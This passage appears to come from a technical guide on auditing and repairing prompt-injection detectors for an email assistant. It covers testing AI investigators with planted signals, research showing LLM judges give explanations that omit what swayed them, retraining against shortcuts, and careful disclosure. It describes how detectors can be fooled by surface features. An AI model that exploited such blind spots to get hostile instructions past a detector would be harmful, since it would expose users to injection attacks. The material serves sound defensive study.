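Other praise in the review could also keep the score up. This is plausible for IMDB, where reviews average 231 words, but less so for SST-2, where sentences average 19. Yet scores changed less on SST-2, so substitution is a more likely explanation there. The scores may also have been too close to 0 or 1 to change much.

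Two other results from the same paper are evidence against the idea that BERT ignores these words. When Ravuru and Srivastava erased the directions in BERT's activations that correspond to the eight IMDB patterns, its accuracy fell from 92% to 72%. Erasing these directions is a much broader change than removing a few words, but the drop suggests that the classifier uses something closely related to those words. BERT's score also fell sharply when the edits removed insults from toxic comments, although insults are as much a part of toxicity as praise is of a good review.

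The sentiment control therefore doesn't show that UNMASK can tell real reliance from mere correlation, because a broken test that never confirmed anything would also have passed. A more informative test would compare three versions of a review that contains plenty of other praise: one with *superb*, one with *magnificent* and one with neither. The owner of an email detector should also include an edit that ought to change the score, such as removing the attack itself. If that edit doesn't change the score, a null result for *ignore* can't show whether the detector relies on that word.

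### How far to trust 94 good edits out of 100

A reviewer audited 100 of UNMASK's accepted edits and found that 94 had kept their true label (95% interval about 88% to 97%) and 98 had removed the intended pattern. Of the 50 edits to sentence pairs, 45 kept their label, as did 49 of the 50 edits to toxic comments. The sample included no edits to film reviews, so the audit can't show whether the sentiment edits swapped one word of praise for another.

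Even a few bad edits can matter when the measured effects are small. If 10% of the edits to sentence pairs changed the true label, a perfect classifier's probability for the old label could fall by up to 10 points on average, which is more than BERT's 7.9-point drop for negation. The actual effect of the bad edits was probably much smaller, because all five failures were borderline, such as softening *never* to *rarely*.

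RoBERTa's results also suggest that the edits left most of the correct labels unchanged. For the three patterns that UNMASK confirmed only for BERT, the same edits moved RoBERTa's scores by less than 3 points. RoBERTa is the more accurate classifier, so its scores should have moved more if the edits had changed many labels.

In the audit, one reviewer checked only five edits per pattern, too few to show that the edits for any particular pattern were sound. An owner should check more edits for the signals that matter most, and see whether the estimated effect remains after removing the bad ones.

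### Asking a judge what it relies on

When the detector is a language model, the owner can ask it why it flagged an email, or what would have to change for it to let the email through. Language models have been surprisingly bad at answering the second question. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had seven models make simple predictions, such as whether someone of a given age and education earns over $50,000. They then asked each model to change the details so that its prediction would flip, and tested the changed version on the same model in a new conversation.

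Without further instructions, the models almost always succeeded, but their changes were so large that they revealed little. To make a house seem expensive, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest possible value for every feature in 46% of cases. When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest change that would work, the success rate on the income task fell from 97% to 36% because the models usually changed too little.

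Unstable predictions don't explain this. For one of the models, 91% of the failed changes still failed under all 50 rewordings of the prediction task. Mayne and colleagues examined 30 written reasoning traces from another model and found no attempt to predict its own behaviour. When they told that model to make such predictions, its success rate on house prices rose only from 21% to 23%.

A judge's stated reasons can also omit something that influenced its choice. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six models to choose the better of two answers and give a reason. They labelled one answer as new and the other as old, then swapped the labels. On factual questions, GPT-4o picked the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it was labelled "new", but never mentioned the date in its reasons. Claude 3 Haiku's choices between pieces of creative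 writing shifted by 71 points, and it never mentioned the date either. An email judge could likewise be influenced by the sender's domain but give reasons that refer only to the message.

Most of those models are old, and a later study of newer ones is more encouraging. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Five other models tried to predict how each would answer a slightly different question, with and without seeing its explanation of the original answer. The study measures an explanation's value as

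(accuracy with it − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it),

which is the share of the possible improvement that it delivers. The models' explanations delivered 11% to 37%, more than explanations written by other models. However, between 5% and 15% led all five predictors to the wrong answer. A judge's explanations are therefore a good source of ideas, but any single one can be badly misleading.

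Having the model test its own edits may help a little. In *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* (2025), Tan, Cheung and colleagues asked GPT-4o which word in a short film review had decided its verdict. Replacing that word could reverse the verdict in 62% of reviews when GPT-4o named the word directly, and in 69% when it first wrote a version with the opposite verdict and checked it. With 100 reviews, that difference could be due to chance.

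The owner should use controlled edits to test the reasons a judge gives, as with any other detector, and should run each edit in a new conversation with the deployed prompt. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that asking a model for an explanation can make its predictions worse, so verdicts given with reasons may differ from those the judge gives in normal use.

### A protocol for testing the investigator

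| Possible failure | Check |
|---|---|
| The investigator misses a real reliance | Plant a known one and see whether it finds it |
| It reports a reliance that isn't there | Give it a classifier with none |
| It repeats what it has read or expects | Ask it without scores, then with shuffled scores |
| Its explanation fits only the texts it has seen | Have it predict the scores of fresh texts before anyone runs them |
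| Its edits change the true label | Have a different model label them without seeing the intended answer |
| Its answer depends on luck | Repeat the whole investigation |
| The models share a mistake | Have people read a sample |

Planting a reliance is the best starting point because it gives the owner a correct answer to compare with. Sheshadri and colleagues did this on a larger scale by building 14 kinds of hidden behaviour into their 56 language models. For a text detector, a short program can add a fixed amount to the log-odds whenever an email has a chosen property. Adding 2 raises a score of 0.05 to 0.28, while adding 0.5 raises it only to 0.08. The investigator sees the final scores but not the program. Some planted signals should be ones that nobody would guess, such as a fax number in the signature, since SAIA did worse on unusual reliances. The owner needs a fair number of these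 tests, because even if the investigator finds 8 of 10 planted signals, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from 49% to 94%.

A classifier that relies on no describable property is harder to build, because every trained detector responds to something. A program can instead compute an arbitrary score from the exact characters of each email. The same email always gets the same score, but no describable property predicts it, so the investigator should report that there is nothing to find. *BAITBENCH* (2026) includes a similar test for agents that build prediction models. It gives the agent a task with no learnable signal and checks whether the agent admits this or produces a false improvement. The owner should also run the investigator on the original detector, without the planted signal, to check that it doesn't report that signal there.

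Prediction accuracy needs a baseline, because a language model can often guess which emails an attack detector will score highly without seeing an explanation. The measure from the 2026 study of self-explanations works here too. Suppose a model that has seen a few scored emails predicts 75% of 200 new results correctly, and 85% once it also has the investigator's explanation. Accuracy has risen by 10 of the 25 percentage points available, or 40% of the possible improvement. Reporting only the 85% would make the explanation look much more useful than it is.

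The model that checks labels should come from a different developer, but it will still make mistakes. UNMASK's checker, Qwen3-32B, agreed with the majority of human annotators on 80.3% of a set of especially ambiguous sentence pairs. It accepted about 16% of the incorrect labels in that set. So people should read a sample of the edits, ideally two people who don't know the scores. They should also read some of the rejected edits, because a checker that rejects most edits of one kind would leave an unrepresentative set of edits.

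Repeating the investigation shows how much the AI's diagnosis varies. Haklay and colleagues found large differences between runs of the same system. Agreement between runs is only limited evidence that the diagnosis is right, since the same model can make the same wrong guess every time. If the detector is a hosted language model, its scores can vary too. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) recommends rerunning the originals alongside the edited versions. If the detector changes its verdict on 4% of unchanged emails, a 5% change on edited emails is very little evidence that the edit had an effect.

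### When two explanations predict equally well

An explanation can pass all of these checks and still be wrong about the signal. In the invented investigation of supplier emails, the agent concluded that the detector relies on numbered steps. It predicted 18 of 20 new results correctly, and its edits supported the conclusion. But turning the steps into a paragraph removed the line breaks as well as the numbers, so the detector might be responding to short separate lines instead.

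If all the fresh emails with numbered lists have short lines, and none of the others do, the two explanations make the same prediction for all 20. Both get 18 right, and testing 2,000 more emails of the same kind wouldn't tell them apart. The owner needs emails for which the two explanations give different predictions. A language model can produce these by rewriting each of the 40 supplier emails in four versions, with and without a numbered list, and with short and long lines. The average scores that follow are invented.

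| | Short separate lines | One paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Not numbered | 0.64 | 0.30 |

Removing the step numbers lowers the classifier's score by 0.03, while joining the lines lowers it by 0.34. The agent's explanation, that the classifier detects numbered steps, predicted the scores well only because numbered steps usually come on separate lines. It would have failed on an invoice with a plain list of items, which has short lines but no numbered steps.

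To find rival explanations like this one, the owner can give a fresh model the high-scoring and low-scoring emails and ask it to list every property that separates them, without mentioning the current explanation. For each listed property that leads to the same predictions as the current explanation, the owner needs a separate set of emails for which the two predictions differ.

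## Repairing the detector and testing again

Once a diagnosis has passed these checks, the owner has to decide what to change. They may need to retrain the detector, correct the labels or adjust the threshold. Sometimes no change to the detector will help.

### Matching the response to the finding

| Finding | Response | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Many apparent misses have the wrong label | Correct the labels and score again | Checking only the errors flatters the detector |
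| The training data lack a kind of attack | Add examples, along with harmless texts in the same form | The detector learns the form instead of the attack |
| The detector relies on a word or layout that the task doesn't need | Add harmless texts that contain it | The detector misses attacks that contain it |
| A signal occurs under both labels, but unevenly | Reweight the data or retrain on balanced groups | Rare combinations leave few texts to train on |
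| The scores separate attacks from harmless texts, but the threshold is wrong | Move the threshold | Results get worse in other categories |
| A different detector catches the missed attacks | Run both | False alarms add up |
| The input lacks information the task needs | Supply it, or narrow the stated use | People forget the limits |

The risk in the first row is easy to overlook. If someone checks only the texts where the detector disagrees with the label, every correction improves the detector's results. A fair check also covers a sample of texts where they agree.

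Moving the threshold is easy, but it affects every category. When Fomin raised the threshold of the Llama-3.1-8B probe from 0.5 to 0.9, the false-positive rate on datasets left out of training fell from 6.8% to 3.7%, but recall on indirect injections also fell, from 66.7% to 53.1%. How much adjusting the threshold helps also depends on the dataset. Using 0.5 instead of the best threshold for each dataset lowered F1 by 17 points on BIPIA but by less than one point on jayavibhav.

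A second detector helps if it catches attacks that the first one misses. At a false-positive rate of 3.0%, Fomin's probe caught 60.4% of indirect injections and Llama Guard caught 27.4%. Llama Guard did better on openly harmful requests. If the owner flags a text whenever either detector does, recall on indirect injections will be between 60.4% and 87.8%, and the false-positive rate will be between 3.0% and 6.0%. The exact figures depend on how often the two flag the same texts, so the owner has to run both on one test set to measure them.

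Narrowing the stated use means telling people what the detector doesn't cover and protecting those cases in another way. For example, the assistant could ask its user to confirm before sending mail to a new address. Such safeguards are useful even with a good detector. In tests with *PI-Hunter* (2026), an automated search for injections, PIGuard was the strongest of three defences, but it still let some hidden instructions through.

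### Two ways to retrain against a shortcut

Ravuru and Srivastava used the patterns that UNMASK had found to repair BERT and RoBERTa. They tried several methods, and two stood out.

The first, deep feature reweighting (DFR), retrains only the network's last layer, using balanced groups of texts. Suppose the email detector relies on the subject-and-body layout, which appears in 2,000 of 10,000 training attacks and 100 of 10,000 harmless texts. Attacks and harmless texts, each with and without the layout, make four groups. The owner takes 100 texts from each group, so the layout is equally common among attacks and harmless texts and no longer predicts an attack. This leaves only 400 texts for retraining, because the smallest group has just 100.

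The second method, a product of experts, trains the classifier alongside a small model that sees only which patterns a text contains. Training multiplies their predictions:

p(y | x) ∝ p_classifier(y | x) · p_patterns(y | b(x)),

where y is a label, x is the text and b(x) lists its patterns. If the patterns already give the right label, the classifier has little left to learn from that text. It therefore learns mostly from texts where the patterns mislead, and it works alone after training. The version that did best on sentence pairs also gives extra weight to rare combinations of pattern and label.

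Ravuru and Srivastava tested the repaired sentence-pair classifiers on HANS, a stress test in which the two sentences share most of their words whether or not the second follows from the first. A classifier that relies on shared words gets about half of the pairs right. The weighted product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0% and lowered accuracy on the ordinary test by at most 1.2 points. The repaired BERT's accuracy on HANS varied considerably between training runs, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. RoBERTa started at 74.5% on HANS and gained 4.1 points.

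For toxic comments, they measured worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among 16 groups of comments. For each of eight identity groups, there was one group of toxic comments and one of harmless comments. DFR raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, while its average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. Earlier researchers had reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.1% with DFR, but needed people to label the groups.

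The better method depended on the task, so an owner should try more than one. The weighted product of experts reached only 64.7% on toxic comments with BERT. On HANS, DFR did no better than ordinary training, and it lowered BERT's score on the ordinary sentence-pair test by 3.4 points. Ravuru and Srivastava think changing the last layer can't undo a reliance on patterns spread across three labels.

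A repair can also reduce one kind of error while increasing another. Ravuru and Srivastava compared two products of experts, one built on UNMASK's patterns and one on the ten insults that simple word counting had found. For all eight identity groups, the version with UNMASK's patterns flagged fewer harmless comments but missed more toxic ones. Similarly, an email detector that has learned not to flag IT notices may also let through fake ones.

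### Why seven standard remedies failed

Fomin tried seven remedies for the probes' poor accuracy on datasets left out of training. The first six results are for Llama-3.1-8B and the last is for Gemma-3-27B.

| Remedy | Change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|
| Penalise a network if its activations reveal the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the directions that identify datasets | −1.75 |
| Give small datasets more weight, in inverse proportion to size | −1.0 |
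| The same, using the square root of size | −0.5 |
| Balance the attack categories | −0.8 |
| Balance attacks and harmless texts | 0.0 |
| Remove the features identified as shortcuts | +0.7 |

None of the remedies comes close to closing the gap. The averages also hide large changes. The first remedy raised accuracy by 13 points on BIPIA but lowered it by 9 on Mosscap. Fomin found no settings that both helped on average and gave stable results, but the search was not exhaustive, so better settings may exist.

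Fomin blames the overlap between the directions that identify datasets and those that identify attacks. The single-label datasets probably contribute too, because no weighting can supply the examples they lack. The toxicity data contain both toxic and harmless comments about each identity group, so DFR had examples of both to balance. Before choosing a method, an owner should count the texts for each combination of signal and label. If a combination has no texts, someone has to add some.

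### What a repair says about the diagnosis

Repairing the detector can test the diagnosis. If the email detector raises false alarms because it relies on short separate lines, adding harmless emails with such lines to its training data should reduce false alarms on new emails of that kind. But adding any harmless emails might reduce them too, so the owner should train a second copy with the same number of randomly chosen harmless emails. The results support the diagnosis only if the repaired detector raises fewer false alarms on the new emails than the second copy does.

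In the toxicity experiments, Ravuru and Srivastava also ran DFR on BERT with groups built from other lists of patterns. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 64.8% with the words from simple counting, and to 68.2% when those words also had to pass UNMASK's statistical tests. UNMASK's own patterns raised it to 71.8%, so much of the improvement was possible without them. The last 3.65 points are the best evidence that UNMASK's patterns describe the problem more accurately than the word lists do.

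They also repaired the film-review classifier using patterns that the edits had not confirmed. Its accuracy barely changed, from 92.1% to 91.9% with DFR and 92.0% with a product of experts. They take this as support for the diagnosis, but accuracy on the ordinary sentence-pair test also barely changed when the weighted product of experts repaired a real shortcut. A shortcut still works on ordinary test data, so testing a repair requires data where the shortcut fails. Results on other collections of reviews were mixed.

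A failed repair doesn't necessarily refute the diagnosis. Edits had confirmed that BERT relies on shared words, but DFR failed to help it on HANS, while a product of experts did help. Someone who tried only DFR might have abandoned a correct explanation. A repair can also fail because it uses too few examples, or because the classifier starts relying on another signal, as probably happened when Fomin removed shortcut features.

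The owner can tell these cases apart by testing the repaired detector with the original controlled edits. If joining the short lines still lowers the score as much as before, the repair didn't remove the reliance, so its failure isn't evidence about whether the reliance caused the false alarms. If the edit no longer affects the score but the false alarms remain, the false alarms must have another cause.

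### Adding harmless lookalikes

*InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) was an early attempt to stop a detector from relying on trigger words. Li and Liu trained a DeBERTa model on public datasets, then gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single word or word fragment can't be an attack, so any token the model flagged revealed a bias. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts, each using one to three of the flagged tokens, and retrained the model with these texts.

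They also created NotInject to measure the problem. They looked for words that ranked much higher by frequency in attacks than in harmless text, and had GPT-4o-mini and three people filter the list. GPT-4o-mini then wrote harmless sentences containing the remaining words. The table shows how each change to the training affected the results.

| Training | NotInject texts passed | Other harmless texts passed | Attacks caught |
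|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 75.2% | 78.5% | 70.2% |
| Adding attacks in 17 formats, such as email and JSON | 64.3% | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Also adding the harmless texts, with further training | 68.1% | 82.1% | 74.8% |
| Also adding the harmless texts, retraining from scratch | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |

Adding attacks alone helped the detector catch more of them but also made it flag harmless uses of trigger words more often. Adding the harmless texts as well more than reversed the increase in false alarms, but only when Li and Liu retrained the detector from scratch. A standard remedy for shortcuts did almost as well on NotInject, at 86.7%, but reduced the share of attacks caught from 76.0% to 65.5%.

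NotInject is a rather easy test of this repair. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the new training texts and the test sentences, apparently from the same prompt, and both contain one to three suspicious words. The 87.3% result shows that the repair works on new texts of the same kind.

Later tests were less favourable. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) published the detector under a new name in *PIGuard*, and the renamed detector would have stopped about 60% of Liu's harmless AgentDojo tasks. Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *CAPTURE*, tested the original detector on prompts about six subjects. On five of them, they report that it missed at least 98% of attacks and flagged at least 98% of harmless prompts. Reversing every verdict on those five subjects would make the detector almost perfect, so the labels may have been swapped, and these figures are best set aside. On the sixth subject, Python code, it missed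 35.7% of attacks and flagged 0.9% of harmless prompts.

Kholkar and Ahuja also trained their own detectors on prompts that GPT-4o wrote for three of the subjects. On test prompts produced the same way, the detectors missed at most 0.15% of attacks and flagged at most 2.05% of harmless prompts. But they passed only 79.0% of NotInject's texts, while InjecGuard passed 87.3%, even though their training prompts included NotInject's trigger words. The near-perfect results on the test prompts may partly reflect GPT-4o's style, a bias that Kholkar and Ahuja acknowledge.

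### Making position uninformative

The November 2026 study *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* tries to remove shortcuts before training. It places 1,010 malicious and 858 harmless instructions inside a quoted document, and 707 malicious and 858 harmless ones after the document. Its baseline rule, which uses only position, is therefore right only 54.4% of the time.

The detector trained on this dataset caught every attack of the familiar types, but it also flagged 21.5% of harmless instructions in documents that were meant for a human reader, such as a request to correct a due date. ProtectAI's version 2 flagged 4.3% of the same instructions. The new detector's higher rate is a serious weakness for an email assistant, because ordinary mail is full of such requests. The new detector also caught only 22.2% of the 60 human-written injections in deepset's test set.

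The study's 24 added attacks led the detector to flag most harmless encoded texts, and a retest did not reveal this problem. Accuracy rose from 80.6% to 97.6% on that test, whose attacks used wording and encodings missing from the added examples. But the test included no harmless instructions split into pieces. The share of those that the detector passed fell from 76.7% to 35.3% after the repair.

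The natural next step is to add harmless encoded and split texts to the training data, but the study leaves this to future work. It also has no comparison detector trained on a version of the dataset where position predicts the label, so the results don't show how much the balanced positions helped. None of the tests used real company mail.

### Retesting after a repair

The owner needs test cases that neither the investigator nor the person making the repair has seen. These should include real mail, because texts from the same generator as the new training examples make a repair look better than it is. Ravuru and Srivastava similarly kept their edited texts out of training so that they could use them to measure reliance afterwards.

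Every earlier category needs another test, including those that had no problems. Retraining can shift all the scores, so the owner first chooses a new threshold on separate data, then compares the two versions text by text. Suppose the old detector flagged 40 of 2,000 harmless emails and the new one flags 30. If 25 emails are no longer flagged and 15 are newly flagged, the difference is

z = (25 − 15)/√(25 + 15) = 1.6,

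which could be due to chance. The 15 new false alarms are worth reading in any case. If 12 of them come from the legal department, the repair has probably created a new problem there. Repeating the training with several random seeds shows whether that problem is a stable effect.

Training on examples written by AI can teach the classifier a new shortcut, such as associating the language model's style with the harmless label. The owner can reduce this risk by having the same model write new examples for both labels.

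To check for the shortcut, the owner has that model reword held-out attacks and harmless emails without changing what they ask for. A model from another developer does the same as a control. The owner then scores all the versions with the old and new detectors. If only the new detector gives lower scores to the first model's wording, it has learned to rely on that style.

### What to record

The report should start with the detector's version, the threshold, the definition of an attack and the dates of the test data. For each category, it should give the number of cases and the intervals around the error rates. It should also state any known overlap between the training and test data. For example, *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* reports minimum overlaps of 3.2% to 27.1% for four test sets in its comparison of guard models.

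Each finding then needs its own entry. This one continues the invented case of the supplier emails.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Error | The detector flags 6% of harmless supplier emails and 1% of other harmless mail |
| Proposed cause | Short separate lines |
| Evidence of reliance | In 40 emails, joining the lines lowered the average score by 0.34, while removing step numbers lowered it by 0.03 |
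| Required by the task? | No |
| Rejected explanations | Words about passwords, numbered steps |
| Repair | 500 harmless emails with short lines, retraining from scratch |
| Result on unseen supplier emails | 1.8% flagged, compared with 5.1% after adding 500 random harmless emails |
| Side effects | Recall on attacks with short lines fell from 84% to 79% |
| Not tested | Languages other than English |

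The report should list the side effects next to the improvement so that the owner can decide whether the trade is worthwhile. It should also name the investigator's model and version, include its instructions, and give its success rate on planted reliances. Finally, it should list any errors that remain unexplained so that the next investigation can start with them.

### Telling the owner without helping attackers

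The full report shows which changes lower the detector's score, and an attacker would want to know that. The owner needs that detail to make repairs, but most other people don't. Staff who use the assistant need to know which tasks the detector doesn't protect. A public version can describe broad categories, their error rates and the test method, and leave out the missed attacks, the edited texts and the exact signals. If the company bought the detector, it should send the details privately to the vendor and allow time for a fix before publishing anything.

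Published research limits what it discloses in similar ways. In their work on surface heuristics, Li and colleagues report overall patterns and avoid details that could help with misuse. Fomin releases the code for training and testing probes but not the trained probes themselves, and argues that the findings give attackers little help because attackers already evade detectors in practice. That argument is reasonable for average results on public datasets, but much less convincing for a list of signals that one company's detector relies on, which could save an attacker a lot of trial and error.
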